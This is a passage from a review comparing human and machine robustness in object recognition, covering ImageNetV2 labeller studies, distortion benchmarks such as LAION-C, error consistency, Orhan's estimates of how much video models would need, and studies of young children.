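| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

No labeller's accuracy differed by more than a point between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The best model lost 5.9 points, although its developers had pretrained it on a billion Instagram photographs. With 1,000 pictures per set, each person's difference is uncertain by about two points either way, so the labellers may have lost a little accuracy, but probably less than the models did. ImageNetV2's pictures are somewhat worse examples of their classes, and this seems to affect classifiers much more than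 trained people.

The labellers all co-wrote the study, and labellers A, B and C had already seen the test images while checking the models' answers. D and E had not, and their results show the same pattern, so memory of the images doesn't explain it. Helping to decide which answers were correct may have raised the labellers' scores, but it should have raised them about equally on both sets.

The labellers had difficulty mostly with animals. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, even the least accurate labeller beat the best model by 2 points on ImageNet and by nearly 8 on ImageNetV2. All five labellers misclassified the same ten pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misclassified 27 pictures, 19 of them showing objects, and only two of the 27 were among the labellers' ten.

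On ImageNet itself, models later caught up with the labellers. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that the best models scored above 97% when any valid label counted, about the same as labeller E. The researchers reviewed the remaining apparent mistakes and found that nearly half were correct, but about 40% were errors obvious to a human reviewer.

### Brief views of distorted pictures

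Most robustness benchmarks came without measurements of human performance. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) supplied them for 17 sets of altered pictures in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They collected 85,120 trials from 90 observers, with four to ten observers per set.

Five of the sets change the style of the picture:

- sketches
- photographs repainted in the style of a painting
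- line drawings made by a program that detects edges
- black silhouettes
- cue-conflict pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another

The other 12 sets include noise, blur, low contrast, missing or false colours, rotation and several ways of scrambling the image. Most of these come in several strengths.

Each observer sat in a dark room and saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask, then clicked on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or aeroplane. The short exposure and the mask limit feedback from later to earlier stages of the brain's visual processing. This makes the comparison fairer, because most image classifiers pass signals forward only once. Before the test, observers practised on 320 undistorted pictures and learned after each one whether they had been right.

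The 52 models had to choose from the same 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues assigned 227 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to these categories and averaged a model's probabilities over the classes in each. The category with the highest average was the model's answer. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models, averaged over the 17 sets.

| Model | Training images before any fine-tuning | Accuracy (%) |
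|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student, a large EfficientNet | 300 million | 82.9 |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8 |
| SWSL, ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8 |
| SWSL, ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7 |
| SimCLR, a ResNet-50 four times as wide | 1.28 million | 67.7 |
| BiT-M, ResNet-50 | 14 million | 65.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.28 million | 55.9 |
| AlexNet | 1.28 million | 43.4 |

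On average, ViT-L was more accurate than people, and Noisy Student was much more accurate. Models did better than people on 12 of the 17 sets, and people did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred pictures. In all five, texture or fine detail is missing or misleading, so the observer has to rely on the object's overall shape.

Geirhos and colleagues ran a regression across all 52 models, comparing those trained on ImageNet alone with those trained on larger datasets and controlling for differences in design. The models trained on more data were significantly more accurate (p = 0.000000005). Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, were not significantly more accurate overall than convolutional networks such as ResNet, which scan the image with small filters (p = 0.86). But the effect of extra data did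 depend on the design (p = 0.02). Together, training data and design explained 58% of the variation in accuracy.

This regression shows that models trained on more data did better, but not how accuracy grows with the amount of data, because it puts models trained on 14 million images in the same group as those trained on 940 million. That group has only 12 models, half of them from the BiT family, so the evidence is weaker than the tiny p-value suggests.

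Individual scores within the group don't rise steadily with the number of training images either. ViT-L, trained on 14 million images, beat both SWSL models, which were trained on 940 million. Among networks with roughly the ResNet-50 design, the score rose 9.5 points from 1.28 million images to 14 million, but only 2.3 more from 14 million to 940 million, though the training methods also differed.

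More data was also neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. The wide SimCLR network was trained only on ImageNet's images, without labels, and matched a ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images. Geirhos and colleagues trace SimCLR's robustness to its data augmentation, because networks trained with labels and the same augmentation did just as well. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer did poorly on nearly all the distortions. To test whether better labels explained CLIP's robustness, the team replaced all of ImageNet's labels with CLIP's predictions and trained a ResNet-50 on them, but it was no more robust than a standard ResNet-50.

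### Do people and models fail on the same pictures?

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still get different images wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to measure this. The metric applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement in the social sciences.

Suppose two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂. If their mistakes were unrelated, the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong would be

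expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, compares this with the agreement actually observed:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means that both observers fail on exactly the same pictures. Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 pictures right. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they share 12 mistakes, both are right on 72 pictures, so the observed agreement is 0.84 and κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. If they share only four mistakes, the observed agreement is 0.68 and κ is 0.

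κ doesn't reflect which wrong answer each observer gave. Its maximum also falls when the two observers' accuracies differ. If a person gets 95% of the images right and a model gets 70%, κ can't exceed about 0.22, even if the model fails on every image the person gets wrong.

On cue-conflict pictures, the average error consistency between two people was 0.33, but between a person and ResNet-50 it was only 0.07. The eight-year-old AlexNet scored 0.08 with people. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the visual system of primates, scored 0.07 with people and 0.71 with ResNet-50. In general, the 16 standard networks in the study agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. Networks with higher standard accuracy made more human-like mistakes on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict pictures or line drawings.

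The 2021 comparison extended this to models trained on more data. Averaged over the 17 sets, CLIP had the highest error consistency with people, at 0.28, compared with 0.21 for ResNet-50. In a second regression, models trained on more than ImageNet had higher error consistency (p = 0.00003). But Noisy Student, the most accurate model, scored only 0.17, about the same as AlexNet.

On the 12 sets where models beat people, the more accurate models did not make mistakes that were more like people's. On the other five, error consistency rose almost in step with accuracy. Part of that rise may come from how error consistency is calculated, because the maximum of its measure, κ, increases as a model's accuracy approaches that of people. On sketches, a few models with large training sets, including CLIP, agreed with people more than they did with standard models.

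Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks fail on the same pictures because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training images. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different designs trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.68. Two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version of ImageNet repainted in artistic styles, had an error consistency of 0.10. The difference was much smaller on silhouettes (0.71 against 0.67), so changing the training images doesn't always change the mistakes this much.

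### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that CLIP had probably seen some of their distortions, such as greyscale and low contrast, in training. Web-trained models have probably seen some of ImageNet-C's distortions too, so Li and colleagues built LAION-C from six artificial distortions.

- Mosaic replaces each small tile of the picture with another picture of similar colour.
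- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches cut from other pictures.

Each distortion has five strengths. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object and geometric shapes about 93%. Li and colleagues removed pictures that showed objects from more than one category, then applied the distortions to 4,368 ImageNet validation pictures from 16 broad categories, which gave 131,040 test images.

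The LAION-C paper checked that its distortions were new by comparing LAION-C and ImageNet-C with the web pictures in LAION. It used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of pictures are in the features a network computes for them. With features from a CLIP model, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models' scores were also lower and more varied on LAION-C than on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C.

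The evidence from accuracy is weak, because a picture with nine tenths of the object hidden would be hard even if the distortion were familiar. The distance is better evidence, but it compares whole collections, so LAION could still contain some photo mosaics or glitch art. Together with the search that easily found ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, the distance makes a good case that the new distortions are rarer on the web.

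Nineteen students completed 11,400 trials in total. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. Each student saw two of the six distortions, so about six students judged each distortion. The machines included 58 vision models, from ordinary ResNets to networks pretrained on billions of pictures, and two general-purpose multimodal models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five distortion strengths.

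| Distortion | Average observer (%) | Best observer (%) | Best model (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 |

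The best models were about level with the best observers on the first three distortions and far ahead on the other three. People still beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. Nobody saw all six distortions, so the overall figure for the best observer combines results from different people. The 67.5% is the result of a single model, EVA-G.

Li and colleagues suspect that some of the models' lead comes from using the background. When stickers cover nearly the whole object, the strip of water or grass that remains may be enough to identify it. Relying on the background can make a classifier fail on a cow at the beach, but here it raises the score because the background still fits the object. The results on stickers and geometric shapes may therefore overstate how well models recognise partly hidden objects.

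GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 50.2%, did better than the average observer but no better than the best observers. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger multimodal models have since appeared. When GPT-4o misidentified an object behind stickers, it usually named something shown on the stickers instead.

To find out how much information survives the distortions, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer pretrained on 2 billion LAION pictures and fine-tuned it on about 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched pictures. So most of the pictures can be classified, and neither the best observers nor the best ordinary models were close to the achievable accuracy. After this fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on LAION-C no longer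 measures how well it handles new distortions, and Li and colleagues ask others not to train on the benchmark.

Networks trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures mostly scored near 20%, well below people. But larger training sets did not always lead to higher scores. The two best models, EVA-G (67.5%) and EVA-02 (66.8%), learned from 30 million and 38 million pictures, and both scored higher than the vision transformer pretrained on 2 billion (57.3%). These counts understate the data they relied on, because EVA's pretraining taught it to reproduce the features of a CLIP model, which had itself learned from hundreds of millions of pictures. EVA-G also used a higher image resolution.

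Error consistency between models and people was at most about 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. But their experiment has only one human answer per picture, so they could not measure how consistent people are with one another. Consistency between people was only 0.33 on cue-conflict pictures, so 0.4 could be close to the human level for some distortions.

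### What makes a comparison fair?

The human scores come from very different conditions.

| Comparison | People | Choices | Time to view a picture | Practice pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet competition | 2 | 1,000 classes, up to five guesses | no limit, about a minute per picture | 500 and 100 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 5 | 1,000 classes, one guess | no limit, median 26 seconds | drawn from a set of 3,000 |
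| Geirhos and colleagues (2021) | 90 | 16 categories | 0.2 seconds, then a mask | 320 |
| Li and colleagues | 19 | 16 categories | 2.5 seconds | 90 |

Viewing time has no clear equivalent for a model that processes every image in the same number of steps. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people might score higher if they saw each image for more than 200 milliseconds, so their result shows only that models beat people who see the images briefly. This matters less for LAION-C, where people had more than ten times as long. Models still beat people by a wide margin on three of its distortions, although more time might have helped people there too.

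Using 16 categories instead of 1,000 helps people more than models, partly because it removes the need to know dog breeds. When Shankar and colleagues left out the dog classes, the labellers' average accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.9 points and the best model's by about half a point. With only 16 categories, the models' lead in the laboratory can't come from knowing breeds better, but the laboratory tests also don't show whether a model can still tell two breeds apart in a distorted picture.

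Practice is harder to match between people and models. The laboratory observers practised on undistorted pictures or on distortions that were not in the test, just as a model should not train on the test distortions. But in the LAION-C experiment, people saw 300 pictures in a row with the same kind of distortion and may have got used to it, an opportunity the models did not have. Test-time adaptation, which helped ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, might have given some models a similar advantage.

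The choice of images can determine whether people or models do better. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) re-examines an earlier study that cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 71 percentage points, while the accuracy of computer models fell by only 14. The study concluded that people use features the models lack. Funke and colleagues repeated the procedure but used a network's own answers to choose the crops. The network's confidence in the correct answer then fell by 99 points at the last step. The original difference came largely from testing the models on crops chosen to be critical for people.

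ImageNet-A favors people, because its makers chose pictures that a network got wrong and people found clear. LAION-C's designers deliberately included distortions that are hard for people, and the overall comparison depends on the mix of distortions. On mosaics, vertical lines and glitched pictures, the best observers average 64.0% accuracy and EVA-02 averages 63.3%. On the other three distortions, the best observers average 46.5% and EVA-G averages 77.2%.

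A high score on one set of pictures can also hide how narrow a skill is. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones. It got 99.95% right, compared with 88.4% for people. When the team changed the lines from black to white, people still got 90.5% right, but the network fell nearly to chance.

Wrong labels can lower people's scores as well as models'. Shankar and colleagues avoided much of this problem by reviewing the answers of both the human labellers and the models.

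Experiments of this kind can't remove the difference in what people and models have seen beforehand. Funke and colleagues note that people bring a lifetime of visual experience to the test, while a model usually learns from a particular set of images. A person who does well after 320 practice pictures could already recognise dogs and chairs before seeing them, so the scores alone can't show whether people need less data than models.

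## How much visual experience would a model need to match human robustness?

Published estimates range from about 14 years of video to more than a trillion years. Both extremes come from Emin Orhan, who trained models on video that resembles everyday human experience and extrapolated to human-level accuracy. The low estimate assumes a much larger model, sharper images and more labelled examples than the high one. Children seem to need less. By about age five, distortion reduces their accuracy barely more than it reduces that of adults.

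### Training on 1,301 hours of video

Each web photograph usually shows a new scene, whereas a person sees the same rooms and objects repeatedly and from many angles. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, therefore used long, continuous recordings. About 500 hours came from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months, and about 160 hours from cameras that adults wore during activities such as cooking. The other 640 hours were films, included because watching films is a common pastime. The video totaled 1,301 hours, or 54 days, and contained 23 million frames.

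Orhan tried two self-supervised methods. Temporal classification cuts the video into 16,279 episodes of just under five minutes and trains the network to identify which episode a frame came from. This favors features that stay the same while the camera and the objects move. DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2 and DINOv3, uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. They receive differently altered versions of the same frame, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. DINO treats the frames as unordered images.

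Neither method teaches a network the names of objects, so Orhan fine-tuned the networks on 13,000 labelled ImageNet images, about 1% of the training set. That is 13 images per class, the same number per class that the two people in the ImageNet competition's human test could consult. Orhan set the human level at 90% top-5 accuracy, which lies between those two people's scores.

Orhan measured robustness with the 17 sets of altered pictures that Geirhos and colleagues had used to compare people and models in 2021. People averaged 72.3% on them. The networks learned the 16 categories from the same roughly 320 practice pictures that the human observers had seen. Some of the distortions resemble those in ImageNet-C, but these sets are separate from both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A.

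Orhan then repeated the training with 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the video, three times each. The smallest samples lasted 1.3 hours. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the hours of video, so each tenfold increase in video added about the same number of percentage points. Orhan extended the lines until they reached the human level.

### From 54 days to a billion years

DINO reached 43.7% on ImageNet with all the video, and its line gains about 4.6 points per tenfold increase. The remaining 46.3 points therefore take about ten tenfold increases, which turn 54 days into roughly 1.5 billion years, close to the 1.4 billion that Orhan reports. In general, since 54 days is 0.149 years,

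years needed = 0.149 × 10^((human level − current accuracy) / gain per tenfold increase)

The gains in the next table are derived from the scores Orhan lists for individual runs. "Current accuracy" is the fitted line's value at 1,301 hours, which can differ slightly from the measured score.

| Test and method | Current accuracy (%) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) | Human level (%) | Tenfold increases needed | Orhan's estimate (years) |
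|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, temporal classification | 42.7 | 7.0 | 90 | 6.8 | 0.9 million |
| ImageNet, DINO | 43.8 | 4.6 | 90 | 10.0 | 1.4 billion |
| Altered pictures, temporal classification | 30.7 | 5.0 | 72.3 | 8.3 | 33 million |
| Altered pictures, DINO | 25.7 | 1.1 | 72.3 | 42 | more than a trillion |

Because the gain is in the exponent, small differences in it change the estimate enormously. The two methods were about equally accurate on ImageNet with all the video, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 1,500. The main reason is that temporal classification did much worse with only 1.3 hours of video (21% against 29%), which makes its line steeper. Poor results with little data can therefore improve a method's forecast.

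The forecasts also extend the lines far beyond the measurements, which cover three tenfold increases in video, by another 7 to 42 tenfold increases. On the altered pictures, the gains from temporal classification were already shrinking. The first tenfold increase added 7.5 points, the second 5.4 and the third only 1.9. If every further increase added 1.9 points, temporal classification would need 22 more increases instead of the forecast 8.

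Orhan expects the estimates to be too low for another reason. The video came from several people and hundreds of films, so it was probably more varied than one person's life, and networks usually learn more from varied data. Sleep hardly matters compared with these uncertainties. The estimates assume 24 hours of viewing a day, and allowing for eight hours of sleep multiplies them by 1.5.

### Does robustness take more experience than accuracy?

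Orhan's estimate for the altered pictures is about 36 times the ImageNet estimate for temporal classification and at least 700 times for DINO. But the ImageNet estimate is for reaching 90% accuracy with five guesses among 1,000 classes, while the estimate for the altered pictures is for reaching 72.3% with one guess among 16 categories. The estimates also depend heavily on the target accuracy. If Orhan had required 95% on ImageNet, about what the better of the two people achieved, the ImageNet estimate would have been about 5 times as high for temporal classification and 12 times as high for DINO.

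The statistical uncertainty is also large. For temporal classification, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.2 to 6.7 million years for ImageNet and 1.4 million to 2.5 billion years for the altered pictures. The intervals for DINO don't overlap, since the ImageNet interval ends at about 300 billion years and the interval for the altered pictures lies entirely above a trillion. But DINO's accuracy on the altered pictures rose only from 22% to 26% as the video increased a thousandfold. This is good evidence that DINO gained almost no robustness from more video, but the rise is too small to give a reliable estimate of how many years of video it would need.

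The tests differed most clearly when Orhan added labels. With 2% of ImageNet's labels instead of 1%, the ImageNet estimate fell from 0.9 million years to 6,400 for temporal classification, and from 1.4 billion to 2.3 million for DINO. When Orhan fine-tuned on the same 2% before the practice pictures, temporal classification's estimate for the altered pictures was still about 38 million years. Here the intervals for temporal classification are far apart (900 to 91,000 years for ImageNet, 1 million to 6.9 billion for the altered pictures). This gap is partly expected, because the extra labelled images are clean photographs, which are much more like ImageNet's test images than like sketches or silhouettes.

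Orhan also froze the networks and trained only a final layer, using all 1.28 million labels. Temporal classification then needed an estimated 3.9 years of video to reach the human level on ImageNet, with an interval of 1.5 to 13.6 years, and DINO needed about 1,000 years. Orhan does not use these figures to compare the networks with people, because the two people in the competition's test had only a few labelled examples per class. Still, the estimate falls from a million years to about four when labels are plentiful, so much of the original ImageNet estimate reflects the difficulty of learning 1,000 classes from 13 examples each. The people tested had an advantage in this task because they already knew many of the classes. Orhan did not make a similar full-label estimate for the altered pictures.

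### Scaling data, model size and resolution together

The networks of 2021 were small, with 25 million parameters (adjustable values) for DINO and 88 million for temporal classification, and they saw images of 224 × 224 pixels. In *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, Orhan (2023) varied model size, image resolution and the amount of video. The video now totalled 4,971 hours, three quarters of it from Ego4D, a collection that 923 people recorded with head cameras during daily activities.

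This time the training procedure hid 80% of the patches in each frame, and the network learned to reconstruct them. Orhan used vision transformers with 22 million to 633 million parameters and trained the largest at three resolutions, up to 476 × 476 pixels. There were six versions of the network in all, and Orhan trained each on 13 samples of the video, from half an hour to the full set. The 78 trained models provided the data for a formula:

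accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)

Here n is the amount of video, d the number of parameters and r the number of pixels per image. The six constants come from fitting the formula to the results. If only the video increases, accuracy is linear in log n, as in 2021. If all three quantities increase, the gains multiply. For example, if quadrupling any one of them raises its bracketed term by 10%, quadrupling the video alone raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 77%, while quadrupling all three raises it to 70% × 1.1³, or about 93%.

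The table shows Orhan's projections. "Fewer labels" means 1% of ImageNet's labels for the ImageNet test and only the practice pictures for the altered-picture test. "More labels" means 2% of ImageNet's labels, plus the practice pictures for the altered-picture test.

| Test | Increase in each quantity | Video (years) | Accuracy with fewer labels (%) | Accuracy with more labels (%) | Human level (%) |
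|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | none (measured) | 0.6 | 59.8 | 71.4 | 90 |
| ImageNet | 2 times | 1.2 | 71.8 | 83.1 | 90 |
| ImageNet | 4 times | 2.3 | 83.5 | 93.6 | 90 |
| Altered pictures | none (measured) | 0.6 | 28.0 | 39.0 | 72.3 |
| Altered pictures | 5 times | 2.8 | 34.7 | 52.7 | 72.3 |
| Altered pictures | 25 times | 14.2 | 45.0 | 70.6 | 72.3 |

A fourfold increase in visual experience is enough to match people on ImageNet, and a 25-fold increase comes within two points of them on the altered pictures. Both results assume the larger number of labels. With only the practice pictures, which were all that people received in the experiment, the 25-fold increase reaches only 45.0%. Orhan argues that the extra labels partly make up for what people already knew about such objects.

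The estimate fell because the 2023 projections rely on a bigger network and sharper images for much of the improvement that the 2021 projections expected from extra video. The new models did not learn more from each hour of video. When Orhan kept the smallest model and the lowest resolution and increased only the video, the estimate for ImageNet was still 1 million to 100 million years. The 25-fold model would have 15.8 billion parameters and see images of 2,380 × 2,380 pixels. Orhan considers this within human bounds, because the retina has about 6 million colour-sensitive cells and the parts of the brain that process vision may have 100 trillion connections.

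The formula has no upper limit, though. Each doubling adds more accuracy than the last, so while the second adds 10.5 points on ImageNet, a third would push accuracy above 100%. Real models have to level off before that, and the 90% target is close to where they would. The projection for the altered pictures is further from the ceiling but relies on a longer extrapolation, particularly for resolution, since the largest images in the experiment had only 4.5 times as many pixels as the smallest. Orhan tried two other formulas, which gave broadly similar results but also require extrapolation.

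In these projections, the robustness target still requires about six times as much video as the accuracy target, with both the model and the images also about six times as large. The mismatch between the two targets affects this comparison too.

One measured score suggests that the training method also matters. With the practice pictures alone, the largest 2023 model scored 28.0% on the altered pictures. Temporal classification scored 29.2% in 2021 with about a quarter of the video and a seventh of the parameters. Its training included blurred, greyscale and recoloured copies of the frames, which resemble some of the test distortions, whereas the 2023 method needs little augmentation beyond cropping. Augmentation may therefore have made up for having much less video and a much smaller model.

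### How robust are young children?

If people became robust through exposure alone, young children should be much less robust than adults. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) tested this with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and pointed to one of 16 icons. Some pictures contained random black and white pixels, and others were scrambled locally.

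Children aged four to six were less accurate than adults even on undistorted pictures, mostly because of a few categories. They recognised 36% of the clocks, for example, while adults recognised 97%. But as the distortion grew, the children's accuracy fell by nearly the same proportion as the adults'. The children also did better on distorted pictures than two networks trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images.

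To compare this with training data, Huber and colleagues estimated how many images a child has seen. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds and looks at about 2.6 points per second, which makes about 254 million fixations. Many of these show almost the same thing, so counting only every third fixation as a new image gives 85 million images, and counting only every 24th gives 11 million.

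*Incorporating simulated spatial context information improves the effectiveness of contrastive learning models* gives a separate figure of about 90 million fixations by age two. However, at its rate of 1.4 fixations per second, a child would have to be awake for the full two years to reach that total.

The gap between children and models depends on how images are counted. BiT-M, a network trained on 14 million distinct images, was about as robust as a child of six or seven, who has seen a similar number on the lower estimate. But BiT-M was trained on each image 30 times, and the total of 420 million is several times the higher estimate for a child of that age. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion images, was about as robust as teenagers of 13 to 15. Counting repeats, it processed 7.2 billion images, about nine times the number of fixations such a teenager has made. That gap is far smaller than the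 one in Orhan's 2021 estimates, but these networks were trained on labelled or tagged web pictures, not continuous video.

Children's mistakes also resembled those of adults. On noisy pictures, error consistency averaged 0.36 between people of different age groups and 0.13 between people and models. On cue-conflict pictures, counting only answers that named one of the two objects, the youngest children went by shape rather than texture 88% of the time and adults 97%. None of the five models did so more than 57% of the time.

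There are reasons for caution about these results. Huber and colleagues used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which favours people over models. Children also performed similarly to adults only relative to their accuracy on undistorted pictures. Absolute accuracy on distorted pictures kept rising with age, most between the youngest group and children of seven to nine. This may explain why *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* takes a different view, citing earlier research in which recognition under clutter, noise or unusual lighting became adult-like only at age ten or later.

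Even younger children can recognise objects from very little information. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, showed 128 children aged three to five the outlines of objects for 100 to 300 milliseconds. Some outlines were distorted and others had parts missing. The children chose between two answers. Four- and five-year-olds beat chance in every condition, and the models in the study rarely matched them, although each model could learn the objects from up to 300 photographs.

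In the full version, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, models matched children only after training on more examples of objects than a child could experience. That result supports the claim about data, but the test used outlines, which have no colour or texture, and models have been weakest compared with people when relying on shape alone. The models might have compared better with children on noisy or low-contrast images.

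Some of this ability may have very early origins. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* reports scans in which infants' brain responses already differed between categories of objects. The scans don't show whether infants can recognise distorted objects, or how much of this category structure was present at birth.

### Models trained on children's head-camera video

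Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) report in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* that standard self-supervised methods do much worse when they learn from children's video recordings than from ImageNet's web photographs. They suggest several possible causes: the camera shakes, objects hide one another, and a child sees few different places.

Aw and colleagues' own model learns to predict a new video frame from an earlier frame and a tenth of the new frame's patches. The earlier frame shows what things look like, so the model can use the new patches to work out how those things moved. They trained it on 868 hours of video from BabyView, a collection of recordings by 34 young children. It judged which of two points was further away with more than 90% accuracy, and nearly matched specialised systems at tracking motion and separating objects from their surroundings. A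 version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

These results show that a model can learn a lot about the physical world from a child's share of video, but they provide little evidence about recognition. Aw and colleagues did not train the model to name objects, so it has no score comparable with those for ImageNet or the altered pictures. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) also trained a model on BabyView but tested its response to physically surprising events.

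Video may be more useful for training when it follows a child's gaze. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* describes models trained on only the part of each frame around where a toddler was looking. From a single 12-minute play session, the models learned to recognise particular objects from different angles, and did better than models trained on what adults had looked at. Toddlers look longer at the objects they hold and often turn them, which gives the model many views of one object. However, this task is easier than recognising any chair in a sketch, because the model only has to recognise the same toy from another side.

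Models that learn words as well as images can depend on web-scale data indirectly. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) used 138 of the 478 hours of video in SAYCam, the children's recordings that Orhan had used, together with what adults said to the children. It selected these clips with X-CLIP, a pretrained model that measures how well speech and video match. This filtering removed much of the mismatched speech that a child would have to sort out alone.

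*HVM-1* (Orhan, 2024), the most direct follow-up to the 2023 projections, used the same 4,971 hours of video but trained networks on clips of about four seconds instead of single frames. With 2% of ImageNet's labels, the best network reached 77.3% top-5 accuracy, compared with 71.0% for a matching network trained on frames. On the altered pictures, it reached 40.2%, compared with 37.4%. Learning from motion seems to help, though less with robustness than with accuracy, and small differences in training could explain part of either gain. Allowing for sleep, the video amounts to a little over a year of a person's visual experience, and the model was still 32 points below people on the altered pictures. Orhan didn't increase the amount of video or the size of the model, so the experiment doesn't test whether 14 years of video and a 25-fold larger model would close that gap.

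## Does robustness grow more slowly than accuracy as training data grows?

Adding training images usually raises accuracy on shifted tests about as fast as standard accuracy, or faster, in percentage points or on the logit scale. But accuracy on shifted tests starts lower, so a model needs far more data to reach the same score on a shifted test than on the standard test.

### Four ways to measure growth

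Suppose ten times as much training data raises a model's standard accuracy from 80% to 90% and its accuracy on a shifted test from 40% to 60%. Which accuracy grew faster depends on how growth is measured.

| Unit | Gain on the standard test | Gain on the shifted test | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 20 | shifted |
| Share of errors removed | 50% | 33% | standard |
| Logits | 0.81 | 0.81 | equal |

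A fourth measure is the amount of data needed to reach a fixed score. This model got 80% on the standard test with the original data, but 60% on the shifted test with ten times as much. If both scores keep rising by 0.81 logits per tenfold increase in data, the shifted score will reach 80% with about 160 times the original data.

The general calculation is short. Let N be the number of training images, and let the standard score in logits be a + s × log₁₀N, so that s is the gain per tenfold increase in data. Let the shifted score be lower by b at every N. The two scores reach a target t when

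standard test: log₁₀N = (t − a) / s

shifted test: log₁₀N = (t − a + b) / s

The difference is b/s, so the shifted test requires 10^(b/s) times as much data. With b = 0.5 and s = 0.25, it requires 100 times as much, even though both curves rise at the same rate. This factor is the same for every target. Halving s to 0.125 raises it from 100 to 10,000. A large factor can therefore result from accuracy improving slowly with data on both tests, even if the gap between them is not large.

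Robustness grows more slowly on the logit scale if each logit gained on the standard test brings only a fraction m of a logit on the shifted one. The shifted score is then m × (standard score) − b, and the model needs a standard score of (t + b)/m to reach the target. The factor becomes

10^([(t + b)/m − t] / s)

With m = 0.8 and the same b and s, the shifted test needs about 320 times as much data as the standard test to reach 50% accuracy, and about 50,000 times as much to reach 90%. When the slope is below 1, this ratio rises with the target accuracy.

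For ImageNetV2, realistic values are a slope of about 0.91 on the logit scale and a b of about 0.48, calculated from AlexNet and the most accurate network in the original ImageNetV2 study. If s were 0.25, reaching 50% accuracy on ImageNetV2 would take about 130 times as much data as reaching 50% on the original ImageNet test set. For 90%, it would take about 1,000 times as much.

These factors also reflect how difficult the images are. The harder half of ImageNet's own test images would require more data than the easier half, even without any distribution shift. Human accuracy on each test would be a better target, but most scaling studies have no human scores.

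### Experiments from 2019 to 2023

The simplest experiment changes the number of training images but not their source. Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, ranging from half of the training set to 1/32 of it (about 40 images per class). Larger subsets gave higher accuracy but the same effective robustness, which is accuracy on ImageNetV2 beyond what standard accuracy predicts. The result was similar when they trained on 500, 250 or 125 of the classes and tested all the networks on the same 125.

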